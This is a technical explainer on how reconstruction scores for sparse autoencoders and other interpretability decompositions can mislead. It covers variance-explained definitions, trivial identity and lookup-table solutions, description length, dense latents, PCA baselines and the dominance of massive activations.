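# When reconstruction scores flatter an interpretability decomposition

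## What a reconstruction score measures

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs by examining the numbers it computes along the way. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every layer it holds a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and researchers mostly take activations from the residual stream, the vector that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that people still use for experiments, the residual stream holds 768 numbers per token. Vision transformers work the same way on patches of an image.

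Looking at these numbers one at a time reveals little, because a single neuron tends to respond to several apparently unrelated things. One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) takes as its starting point. Under this hypothesis, the network stores many more concepts than it has dimensions. It gives each concept a direction and uses only a few concepts on any one input, so overlapping directions rarely interfere. If that is right, each activation is a weighted sum of a few of these directions, and anyone who could recover the terms could read what the network is representing at that point.

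A decomposition rewrites activations as combinations of parts for people to interpret. According to *Can SAEs capture neural geometry*, an article from the interpretability company Goodfire, researchers first hoped that each part would be a direction representing a single concept, with a coefficient something like the concept's intensity. They no longer think this holds everywhere, but the parts remain in use. A 2026 post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability work, describes using them as probes to monitor transcripts. The usual grade for a decomposition is its reconstruction score, which measures how closely the parts add up to the original activation.

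### The sparse autoencoder

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the most common decomposition. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the basic version as an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}$$

The activation $x$ has $d$ numbers, and the code $z$ has $n$, where $n$ is usually much larger than $d$. The encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each of $n$ learned vectors, adds a bias, and applies ReLU, which sets negative results to zero. The decoder has one learned direction for each entry of $z$. It multiplies each direction by its coefficient, then adds the results and a constant vector $b_{pre}$ to produce the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The full set of decoder directions is the dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov,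 Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses 73,728 directions for Google's small open model Gemma-2-2B, which is 32 for every dimension of the activation.

Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of the coefficients, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$ that the experimenter chooses, and it pushes most of them to zero. The sum stands in for the number of non-zero coefficients, which changes only in whole steps and so has no gradient that training could use. Penalising the sum also makes the non-zero coefficients too small, an effect Rajamanoharan and colleagues call shrinkage. Suppose the activation is the single number 1, the SAE has one latent with coefficient $z$, and $\lambda = 1$. The loss is $(1-z)^2 + z$, which is smallest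 at $z = 1/2$, although $z = 1$ would reconstruct the activation exactly.

Gao and colleagues avoid the penalty with a TopK encoder, which keeps the $k$ largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then the squared distance plus an auxiliary term that reactivates unused latents.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) calls the units of the SAE "features", as does much of the literature. It is safer to call them latents and keep "feature" for something the model itself represents. A latent is one coefficient of an SAE together with its direction. Korznikov and colleagues separate the two in their notation, writing $\mathbf{f}_j$ for the directions the model is supposed to use and $\mathbf{d}_j$ for those the SAE has learned. Researchers choose how many latents an SAE has, such as 73,728, but nobody knows how many features Gemma-2-2B has or whether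 any given latent corresponds to one.

### From squared error to variance explained

The plainest reconstruction score is the mean squared error (MSE), the first term of the loss averaged over many tokens:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$$

An MSE can't be interpreted on its own. The table compares two layers of an invented model, each with an SAE whose MSE is 4. The variance is the average squared distance of a layer's activations from their mean.

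| | Layer A | Layer B | Layer B, all values multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 4 | 4 | 400 |
| Variance | 200 | 5 | 500 |
| MSE ÷ variance | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Variance explained | 98% | 20% | 20% |

The SAEs on layers A and B have the same MSE, but the one on layer A captures nearly all the variation and the one on layer B captures very little. In the last column, a change of units makes the MSE a hundred times larger without changing the quality of the reconstruction. This is why *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of an image model, uses variance explained as its main measure.

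The ratio in the third row is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, define it as

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}, \qquad \text{variance explained} = 1 - \mathrm{FVU}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. The same quantity also goes by the name of normalised MSE, as in *Mind the Tail* (2026). Zero means a perfect reconstruction, and one means that the SAE does no better than someone who answers with the mean activation every time. Papers often describe variance explained as running from 0 to 1, but nothing in the formula stops it from going below zero. Delisle and Tan mark some released dictionaries whose FVU is above one.

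The companion number is L0, the average count of non-zero latents per activation:

$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}\,\|z\|_0$$

If three tokens activate 50, 60 and 100 latents, L0 is the average, 70, whatever the size of the dictionary. A high L0 means a dense code. L0 also depends on how "active" is defined. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, counts a latent as active only if its value exceeds a small threshold.

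### Centring and normalising

Leaving the mean out of the FVU's denominator can make a useless reconstruction score well. For example, the activations (10, 1), (10, −1), (10, 2) and (10, −2) have mean (10, 0) and variance 2.5. A reconstruction that is always (10, 0) contains no information about which of the four it came from. Its mean squared error is also 2.5, so its variance explained is zero. If we don't subtract the mean and instead divide by the average squared length of the activations, which is 102.5, the same reconstruction scores 1 − 2.5/102.5, or 97.6%.

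Some published work uses the uncentred version. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) reports it under the usual name, explained variance, but states that the activations are not centred and that the calculation excludes tokens whose squared length is more than 20 times the layer's median, so readers can take both choices into account. It is also easy to leave out the mean by mistake. Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher, did this in one calculation on the small model Pythia-70M, and including the mean lowered the score at one layer from 0.80 to 0.72.

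Some papers compute the variance of the residual instead of its squared length. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) and *Feature Starvation* both use

$$1 - \frac{\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(x_i - \hat{x}_i)}{\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(x_i)}$$

A constant offset has no effect on this formula. If a reconstruction of the four activations is perfect except that every first coordinate is 3 too high, every residual is (−3, 0), so the residual variance is zero and the score is 100%. The squared error is 9, so under Delisle and Tan's definition the FVU is 3.6 and the variance explained is −260%. In practice the two versions should be close on the training data, because training on squared error pushes the decoder's constant vector towards removing any such offset. They can differ more on other data.

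The effect of normalising activations depends on whether each token gets its own scale factor. Templeton and colleagues multiply all activations by the same number, which cancels out of the FVU. Gao and colleagues centre each token's activation by subtracting the mean of its coordinates, then scale it to length one, before encoding it and measuring the error. This per-token scaling gives short activations as much weight as long ones.

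Suppose there are ten tokens, two with activations (100, 0) and (−100, 0), four with (0, 1) and four with (0, −1). The mean is zero. An SAE reconstructs each of the two long activations with an error of length 1 and returns zero for the other eight. The total squared error is 2 + 8 = 10 and the total variance is 20,008, so the variance explained is 99.95%. If we scale every activation to length one, and its reconstruction by the same factor, the error on the long activations almost vanishes but the error on the short ones is still 8. The total variance is now 10, so the variance explained for the same SAE on the same text drops to about 20%.

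The second number is defensible because most transformers rescale the residual stream at each token before each layer processes it, so an activation's raw length affects the model less than squared error suggests. But only the first number matches the definition, and the two numbers are not comparable.

Another variant weights tokens in much the same way, though it isn't described as normalising. In *StefanHex's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, Heimersheim pointed out that the code of two popular SAE libraries seemed to divide each token's error by its squared distance from the mean, then average the ratios. On the ten invented tokens this again gives 20%. One commenter thought it must be a bug, since the denominator can be arbitrarily close to zero. Heimersheim found that the two versions were roughly proportional across SAEs on one layer, but that the factor changed from layer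 to layer. Comparisons within a single paper may therefore hold whichever formula is used, but comparing scores between papers requires knowing the formula, how each token was treated and any filter on tokens.

### Why this became the standard score

Nobody has a list of the features in a real language model. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) say this is why researchers fell back on measures that need no labels, such as sparsity and fidelity. A reconstruction score needs only activations, and researchers can generate as many of those as they like.

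The score is also quick to compute. The documentation of the *SAE Bench* software lists about nine minutes on one consumer graphics card for the core evaluation of an SAE on Gemma-2-2B, with no setup. The suite's causal editing test takes 45 minutes per SAE, after 45 minutes of setup. The score is also close to what training optimises, so a better optimiser or a larger dictionary tends to improve it directly. Templeton and colleagues had no gold standard for the quality of a dictionary. They called their training loss "a useful proxy", given a sensible penalty weight, because dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable latents. The score can also be used for methods without a dictionary, such as natural language autoencoders, in which one language model turns an activation into text and another rebuilds the activation from that text.

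Korznikov and colleagues spell out a reason for using reconstruction scores, beyond convenience, that many papers leave implicit. If an SAE can use only a few latents per token, directions that point the wrong way should greatly reduce its accuracy, so a good reconstruction from a sparse code is a sign that the directions are right. This expectation is reasonable, but it is an empirical claim that does not follow from the formulas.

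### What the number leaves open

Variance explained does not account for the number of parts a decomposition uses. Gao and colleagues point out that reconstruction becomes trivial as the number of active latents (L0) approaches the dimension of the activation, so a score reported without L0 is nearly worthless. The usual remedy is to plot reconstruction against L0 and prefer the method with the better curve. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, object that such plots treat L0 as a free choice with no correct value.

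A short code also doesn't have to consist of the parts the model uses. For example, a model might have one direction for French, (1, 0), and another for legal language, (0, 1), so that a French contract produces the activation (1, 1). A dictionary with both directions rebuilds this activation exactly with two latents, but a dictionary with a single diagonal direction for "French legal text" needs only one. If the two concepts always occur together in the test data, the second dictionary has the same FVU and a lower L0, even though it lacks the two separate directions the model uses. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the concepts behind real activations are unobserved and that no single score can establish an SAE's quality.

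The FVU also doesn't measure whether a person can understand the latents. It depends only on the original activations and their reconstructions, so it can be just as low when every latent fires on unrelated words.

Finally, the model may or may not still work when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states that variance explained measures how well the activation is reconstructed, not how the errors affect later computation. To measure those effects, researchers run the model on the reconstruction and report the rise in its next-token loss (the splice cost) or the share of a crude ablation's damage that the reconstruction avoids (loss recovered).

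Other scores address the remaining gaps. Chanin (2026) says in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that the field relies on proxy measures from the SAEBench library. Three of them come up very often.

In automated interpretability, a language model reads passages that activate a latent and writes a short description of what they have in common. The score measures how well a language model can predict, from that description alone, whether new passages activate the latent.

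Sparse probing starts from a labelled concept, such as positive sentiment, and picks the few latents whose average activity differs most between texts with and without it. A linear classifier then predicts the concept from those latents alone, often from just one, and its accuracy is the score.

RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models) tests causal editing. The experimenter copies selected latent values from one entity to another, such as from Tokyo to Paris, and puts the decoded result back into the model. The score averages success at changing the intended fact (the model now places Paris in Japan) with success at leaving other facts alone (people in Paris still speak French).

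## Compare the score with solutions that explain nothing

A variance explained of 90% is hard to judge until we know what a worthless decomposition would score. We can write two worthless decompositions by hand, without any training, that both score 100%. One keeps a latent active for every number in the activation and the other keeps only one latent active, so they sit at opposite ends of any plot of reconstruction against L0.

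### The identity

Take an activation with $d$ numbers and give the SAE $2d$ latents, two for each number. One latent of each pair holds the number when it is positive, and the other holds its size when it is negative:

$$z = [\mathrm{ReLU}(x),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)], \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = x$$

For the activation (3, −2), the code is (3, 0, 0, 2), and the decoder computes (3, 0) − (0, 2) = (3, −2). This is an ordinary SAE whose directions are the coordinate axes and their negatives. Each coordinate has two latents, one for positive values and one for negative values. One of the two is active unless the coordinate is exactly zero, so L0 is about $d$. Gemma-2-2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, so the construction needs 4,608 latents, far fewer than the 73,728 in the dictionary described earlier.

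This decomposition explains 100% of the variance. Splicing its reconstruction into the model doesn't change the loss, because the reconstruction is identical to the original activation. Researchers sometimes train an SAE twice from different random starts and count how many latents recur. Here all of them do, because the construction involves no randomness. But each latent is just the positive or negative part of one residual stream coordinate, and the decomposition was supposed to explain those coordinates.

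Any $d$ perpendicular directions and their negatives work as well as the coordinate axes, so infinitely many dictionaries get a perfect score, and the score can't be used to choose among them.

A large dictionary can hide this solution. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describe an SAE in which a small group of latents rebuilds the whole activation and each of the others responds to one particular pair of adjacent tokens. If the SAE has 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B, rebuilding the activation takes 4,608 of them, and the other 69,120, or 94%, are perfectly readable. An interpretability score averaged over latents would be very high, even though about 2,304 unreadable latents and perhaps one readable latent are active on any given token. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend also plotting an average that weights each latent by how often it fires.

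### The lookup table

The identity's L0 of 2,304 makes it easy to detect, but a low L0 is not a sufficient safeguard. In a footnote, Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent can reconstruct perfectly while being "completely structureless and uninteresting".

The construction gives every possible activation its own latent, whose direction is that activation scaled to length one. The encoder takes the dot product of the incoming activation with every direction and keeps the largest. This is always the dot product with the activation's own direction, and it equals the activation's length. Multiplying the direction by that length returns the activation exactly. L0 is 1 and the variance explained is 100%, but the only explanation of each activation is its row number in a lookup table. *SplInterp* (2025) shows that SAEs generalise k-means clustering,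 which replaces every point with the centre of its cluster. The lookup table is the case with one cluster per point.

Testing on new text exposes a table built from a finite training set, and a table that also worked on new text would be too large to train. If activations pointed evenly in all directions of a 2,304-dimensional space, the table would need around $10^{1150}$ entries to capture 90% of the squared length of each activation. But researchers do widen their dictionaries while holding L0 fixed, and each increase in width makes reconstruction easier. Gao and colleagues say that comparing squared error across dictionary sizes isn't fair, because a wider dictionary has a looser information bottleneck.

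### Counting the bits

L0 ignores the cost of saying which latents are active, and that cost grows with the dictionary. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose to count it. Suppose we want to send activations to a friend who already has the decoder. For each token we must name the active latents and give their coefficients. With $D$ latents in the dictionary and $B$ bits per coefficient, the description length is at most roughly

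$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

Among SAEs with the same error, they choose the one with the shortest description.

The table applies the idea to activations with 2,304 numbers, at 8 bits per number, across 500 million tokens. Choosing 160 of the SAE's 73,728 latents takes $\log_2\binom{73{,}728}{160}$, or about 1,640 bits, and the coefficients take another 1,280. (The bound above gives about 3,870 in total because it also includes bits for the order of the latents.) The lookup table stores the activations in full, so the friend needs only a row number.

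| | Identity | SAE with L0 = 160 | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents | 4,608 | 73,728 | 500 million |
| Code, bits per token | 18,432 | 2,921 | 29 |
| Dictionary, bits per token | under 1 | 3 | 18,432 |
| Total, bits per token | about 18,430 | about 2,920 | about 18,460 |

If we count only the code, the lookup table looks a hundred times better than the SAE. The dictionary row reverses this, because the lookup table takes up more than a terabyte and the SAE's dictionary takes up about 170 megabytes. Once we divide the lookup table's size over the tokens it serves, it is slightly worse than sending the raw activations.

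Ayonrinde and colleagues leave the dictionary out of the description length because, they argue, its size is fixed and becomes negligible with enough data. That holds for an ordinary SAE, but a lookup table grows with the data, so its size per token never shrinks. Their example avoids this problem by giving the table a row for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, which makes the row number about 2,000 bits long. They report 13,993 bits for this table on GPT-2, which is 7 times the length of the row number. But their formula adds the coefficient's 7 bits to that length instead of multiplying by 7, which gives about 2,006 bits. The SAE in their comparison uses 1,405 bits, so it still beats the table, but by much less. A table with rows only for sequences that occur in the data would easily beat the SAE unless we counted the bits in the dictionary.

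*Structuring Sparsity* (2026), which studies groups of directions that switch on together in an image model, closes this gap. Its description length has four terms: the choice of active groups, their coefficients, the residual, and the bits for the dictionary divided by the number of tokens. The number of tokens needs to be stated because, over one million tokens, the SAE's dictionary in the table above would add about 1,360 bits per token instead of 3.

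The residual matters just as much, because these comparisons allow errors in the SAE's reconstruction but not in the raw activation. Ayonrinde and colleagues call their comparison "slightly unfair" for this reason. Their GPT-2 SAE explains 93% of the variance, while the 768 raw numbers are treated as exact and take 7 bits each, or 5,376 in total. The unfairness is more than slight. By a standard result on lossy compression, sending a number with an error of at most a fraction $f$ of its variance needs no more than $\tfrac12\log_2(1/f)$ bits on average, given an ideal code. For $f = 0.07$ that is 1.92 bits, or about 1,470 for all 768 numbers. The SAE needs 1,405 by their bound and about 1,100 by the exact count of possible sets, so its advantage of almost four to one shrinks to between 5% and 25%. Real rounding schemes need more bits than the ideal code, but real activations are also correlated,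 which reduces the number of bits needed.

Their second requirement doesn't distinguish the SAE from the identity either. They ask for "independent additivity", meaning that we can understand each part without knowing the others. They say any linear decoder satisfies the definition, and the identity has a linear decoder.

Description length discourages pointless merging better than L0 does. Suppose two concepts are each present on 10% of tokens, independently of each other. An SAE can have one latent for each, or three latents that never fire together: one for the first concept alone, one for the second alone, and one for both. The three-latent version always has a lower L0, here 0.19 against 0.20. But encoding which latents are on takes more bits per token with three latents (0.954) than with two (0.938). If the concepts appear together on 9% of tokens, three latents take only 0.60 bits,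 while two still take 0.94. The merged latent for "French legal text" could shorten the description in the same way, because description length depends on how often concepts occur together in the data, not on how the model uses them.

As a test, Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs of different widths on MNIST, a set of small handwritten-digit images, and compared those that reached the same error. Narrow SAEs with a high L0 learned small fragments, and wide ones with a low L0 learned nearly whole digits from the dataset. An SAE between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its latents looked like pen strokes. This is the result one would hope for, but it concerns pixels, and strokes were judged to be the right parts by eye. For a language model, description length is a good way to rule out the lookup table, but it is only weak evidence that latents are better than neurons.

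### How density creeps in

An SAE with a generous L0 can drift towards something like the identity map. Gao and colleagues describe how an SAE that may use $k$ latents per token can assign them to the $k$ directions that carry the most variance, and keep those latents active on nearly every token. When $k$ is small, this works less well than a code in which each latent fires rarely, but it becomes competitive as $k$ approaches the width of the activation.

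To look for such solutions, they measured how often the most active latents fired in SAEs trained on GPT-2 small (width 768). Dense solutions began to appear around $k = 256$ and were clear at $k = 512$, where widening the dictionary also reduced the squared error much less than at smaller $k$.

Two other measures got worse at $k = 512$. The best single latent identified known properties of the text less accurately, over 61 classification tasks, and removing one latent affected the model's predictions more broadly. Both measures had been improving as $k$ rose, so a lower L0 isn't always better. The trouble is confined to codes in which the number of active latents approaches the number of dimensions in the activation. A third measure, how well simple token patterns predicted when latents fired, was misleading. Gao and colleagues found that a small dictionary of 2,048 latents scored well on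 it at $k = 512$, because a latent that fires almost everywhere is trivial to predict.

Dense latents can also appear at a modest L0. As Smith and colleagues point out, L0 determines the average firing frequency but not how much the frequency varies between latents. In a dictionary of 73,728 latents with L0 = 160, every latent might fire on about 0.2% of tokens, or 100 latents might fire on every token while the remaining 73,628 contribute another 60 active latents per token on average. Both SAEs have the same L0, but the second describes most of each activation with a fixed set of 100 coordinates. A histogram of firing frequencies shows the difference.

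### Whether dense latents are a defect

Researchers disagree about what to do with the dense latents that such a histogram shows. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) counts a latent as dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens, and argues that many dense latents reflect something real in the model.

Their main experiment used a late layer of Gemma-2-2B. They found the subspace spanned by an SAE's dense latents, removed it from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents reappeared. Density therefore comes from a particular part of the activations, not from training noise. The experiment doesn't show whether the individual latents are features, since any SAE would use latents to represent a subspace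 that is active on every token.

The geometry suggests that the latents are closer to coordinates. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens have a partner pointing in almost exactly the opposite direction, which is the identity construction applied to a single line. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop version of the work by Sun and colleagues, reports that the two partners are never active at once. This counts against an earlier guess by Gao and colleagues, who saw such opposites in GPT-2 and thought training had failed, with one latent cancelling spurious activity in the other. Cancelling would require both to be active. The workshop paper also reports that the dense subspace is the same whatever the random start, while the latents inside it change. We would expect this if the model uses the subspace and the SAE's axes for it are arbitrary.

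Sun and colleagues do find a specific role for some dense latents. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or document, which a model could plausibly need at every token. In the late layer, 21 dense latents, a fifth of the dense latents in that layer, raise or lower the probability of next tokens that begin with a given letter. One pair helps control how confident the model's prediction is. Removing the pair changed the spread of the output probabilities, and the change was much smaller when the researchers froze the rescaling step through which they thought the pair worked. This intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation with firing patterns. Still, by their own count, they explained less than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

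Smith and colleagues trained SAEs that set a coefficient to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. To remove dense latents, they added a penalty that grows with the square of a latent's firing frequency. On Gemma 2 9B, this largely eliminated latents that fire on more than about a tenth of tokens, and reconstruction got only slightly worse. Interpretability scores weighted by frequency stayed the same or improved. But they weren't sure this was progress, because the penalty might just split one unreadable latent into several rarer, equally unreadable ones. A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of their notes that covers this work, had a related worry that if dense latents are axes of a subspace the model really uses all the time, breaking them up moves the SAE further from the model even as its interpretability score rises. Smith and colleagues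 agreed that this was plausible.

The evidence favours Sun and colleagues' claim about the subspace but leaves the individual latents in doubt. Variance explained by dense latents doesn't support the claim that a few rarely used parts account for each activation. It is worth reporting how many latents fire on more than 10% of tokens, and how much the variance explained drops without them.

### Baselines to plot

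The two hand-made solutions are at the ends of the plot. Between them, a few simple baselines show how much variance one can explain without an SAE.

Reconstructing every activation as the mean activation uses no latents and explains 0% of the variance by definition. This baseline is still worth running through the evaluation code, because any other result means the code uses a different formula, such as the uncentred one.

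Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions in order of how much variance they carry. Rank-$k$ PCA keeps the mean and the top $k$ directions and discards the rest. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$, then

$$\text{variance explained} = \frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_k}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d}$$

If the principal components have variances of 6, 3 and 1, the first explains 60% of the variance and the first two explain 90%. No other fixed set of $k$ directions has a lower squared error than the first $k$ components. An SAE can choose different directions for each token, so a closer comparison keeps the $k$ components with the largest coefficients on that token. SAEs beat both the fixed and per-token versions on all nine language models that Delisle and Tan tested at 64 coefficients.

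Matching on the number of coefficients still favours the SAE, because fixed PCA needs no extra bits to identify which components it used. The 2,921 bits per token in the earlier example are enough to encode 365 PCA coefficients at 8 bits each. An SAE with L0 = 160 should therefore be compared with both rank-160 and rank-365 PCA.

The raw basis is cheaper still: keep the $k$ largest coordinates of the activation and drop the others. Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, worked with vectors of 64 numbers that summarise a year of satellite images for each ten-metre square of land. They measured how much variance the largest coefficients explain:

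| Coefficients kept, out of 64 | PCA basis | Raw basis |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 75% | 48% |
| 16 | 88% | 71% |
| 32 | 98% | 92% |

An SAE that explained 95% of the variance of these vectors with L0 = 32 would be worse than PCA, even though its score would sound impressive. An L0 of 32 is half the width of these vectors but only 1.4% of the activation width in Gemma-2-2B, so L0 should always appear next to the activation width. Benson and colleagues found that their trained SAEs beat every baseline at matched sparsity, including a dictionary of random directions.

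Raw coordinates are also a useful baseline for scores other than reconstruction. In the classification tests by Gao and colleagues, the best single coordinate of the residual stream gave an average loss of 0.600, so the latents needed a lower loss to show any benefit.

The comparison is more demanding inside a transformer's MLP blocks, where the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. This makes individual neurons units of the computation, unlike the axes of the residual stream. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that nobody knows how much SAEs add over these neurons, because recent work on tracing a model's computation hasn't applied the same method to both. It calls for every new dictionary method to include the comparison. Neurons may not be easier to interpret than SAE features, since even the circuits traced through neurons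 contain too many of them for a person to interpret easily.

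## Find out which part of the activation supplies the variance

The smallest PCA baseline keeps the mean and one direction out of thousands, the first principal component (PC1). Delisle and Tan measured ten language models and found that PC1 alone carried between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. An SAE trained on a layer near the top of that range can explain 99% of the variance while reconstructing the variance outside PC1 poorly. Delisle and Tan call this remaining variance the content variance and score it separately.

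### Massive activations

The variance on PC1 comes from a few enormous numbers. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran short sentences through LLaMA2-7B and looked at the residual stream in a middle layer. Out of about 40,000 numbers, at most four were "massive activations", a term for single numbers in the vector, not whole vectors. The largest was around 2,000, while the median of all the numbers was about 0.2. The massive activations were always in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

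These numbers hardly change from one text to another. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set all four to zero, the model's average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69% to 37%. When they set them to their average values instead, accuracy stayed the same. The model depends on these numbers, but they carry almost no information about the text.

Their main use seems to be in attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. An attention head spreads a fixed total weight over the tokens it can read from, even when none of them is relevant. Many heads put most of the weight on an uninformative token, usually the first, which researchers call an attention sink. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how massive activations help to create sinks:

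1. One or two early blocks write huge values into a few coordinates at certain tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, so it reaches these blocks in a similar state whatever the word is. In the seven models they tested, at least 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first.
2. Each later layer adds to the residual stream, so the values persist until a block near the end cancels them.
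3. Before each layer reads the stream, the model rescales it. At these tokens the huge coordinates crowd out the rest, which leaves nearly the same vector every time. Heads can learn to use that constant vector as a default target.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise reports that massive activations appear within one layer and keep a stable direction afterwards. A good model doesn't need them. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an extra rescaling step after each block, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520 and the model predicted text slightly better, though the attention sinks remained. SAE scores may therefore not be comparable between models with different normalisation.

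A few tokens with massive activations can dominate the variance. If a fraction $p$ of tokens lies at a distance $D$ from all the others along one direction, the variance along that direction is $p(1-p)D^2$. In GPT-2, about 1.4% of the tokens in Delisle and Tan's test text have massive activations. Their error figures imply that these tokens lie roughly 3,000 units from the others, while the typical distance from the mean in all other directions combined is about 64. The variance along the one direction is then 0.014 × 0.986 × 3,000², or about 124,000, compared with 64², or about 4,100, in the other directions, so PC1 accounts for 97% of the variance.

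Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) proved a related result for activations without the mean subtracted in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*. They showed that the strongest direction must carry at least the squared length of the longest token activation. When they stopped an early block in Llama 3 8B from writing to the first token, the activations did not concentrate on one direction.

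Models learn this concentration of variance. In Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan found that PC1 carried 5% of the variance at the input, 93% a third of the way through the model, and 6% after the final rescaling. In untrained copies, it carried about 4% to 5% throughout.

### Splitting the score in two

The error $x - \hat{x}$ has a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it. By Pythagoras, the squared lengths of the two parts add up to the squared length of the whole. The same holds for the activation's distance from the mean. Write $E_1$ and $E_c$ for the average squared errors along PC1 and outside it, and $V_1$ and $V_c$ for the variances. PC1's share of the variance is $w_1 = V_1/(V_1+V_c)$, so

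$$\mathrm{FVU}_{total} = \frac{E_1 + E_c}{V_1 + V_c} = w_1\,\frac{E_1}{V_1} + (1-w_1)\,\frac{E_c}{V_c}$$

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{total} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{PC1} + (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{content}$$

In Delisle and Tan's SAEs, the error along PC1 makes up less than 0.3% of the total error. Dropping that term gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{content}}{\mathrm{FVU}_{total}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w_1}$$

The approximation was within 0.2% of the measured ratio on every model. Because the dropped term can't be negative, dividing the FVU published in another paper by $1-w_1$ gives an upper bound on the content FVU. For example, if the FVU is 1% on a layer where PC1 carries 95% of the variance, the content FVU could be as high as 20%.

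For Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 carries 99.888% of the variance, so $1/(1-w_1)$ is 1/0.00112, or about 890. The SAE's total FVU is 0.037%, which most papers would report as 99.96% of variance explained, but its content FVU is 33%. The table covers this model and five others, all with 64 latents active per token.

| Model | Explained by PC1 alone | Explained by the SAE | Content variance explained by the SAE | Content FVU ÷ total FVU |
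|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.89% | 99.96% | 67.0% | 892 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 85.9% | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 74.5% | 31 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 98.7% | 71.6% | 22 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 95.3% | 79.2% | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 78.3% | 3.3 |

The Qwen SAE scores best of the six on total variance and worst on content variance. Its 64 latents explain only 0.07 percentage points more variance than PC1 alone. They are still useful, since even 64 further principal components would leave 59% of Qwen's content variance unexplained.

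PC1 still matters to the model's predictions. Fixing Qwen's PC1 coefficient at its average raised the next-token loss from 2.58 to 8.44 nats. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same change raised the loss from 2.60 to 4.61 nats, but replacing the coefficient with its average at each token position left the loss at 2.60. An SAE for Llama therefore has to reconstruct PC1 accurately, although the model needs only the token's position from it.

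### Why the most important latents change from run to run

A TopK SAE can reconstruct a single direction in infinitely many ways. Suppose PC1 is (1, 0, 0) and a token's activation is (100, 0, 0). One training run might learn the directions (0.5, 0.87, 0) and (0.5, −0.87, 0). With a coefficient of 100 each, their second coordinates cancel and they sum to (100, 0, 0). Another run might learn (0.5, 0, 0.87) and (0.5, 0, −0.87), which work equally well. The cosine similarity between any direction from one run and any from the other is only 0.25. TopK limits how many latents fire but not how large their coefficients are, so the training loss doesn't favour one pair over the other, or either pair over a single latent along PC1.

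Delisle and Tan found such partly aligned latents in all ten models and called them tiles. Each dictionary had between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1% of the latents in use. They counted a latent as shared if it had a cosine of at least 0.7 with some latent in another run. At most 2.6% of tiles were shared, compared with roughly half of all latents.

The tiles matter because they take up many of the top places in importance rankings. Researchers commonly rank latents by setting each to zero in the reconstruction and measuring how much the model's loss rises. In GPT-2, on average only 5.5% of the top 50 latents also appeared in another run, compared with 47% of the whole dictionary.

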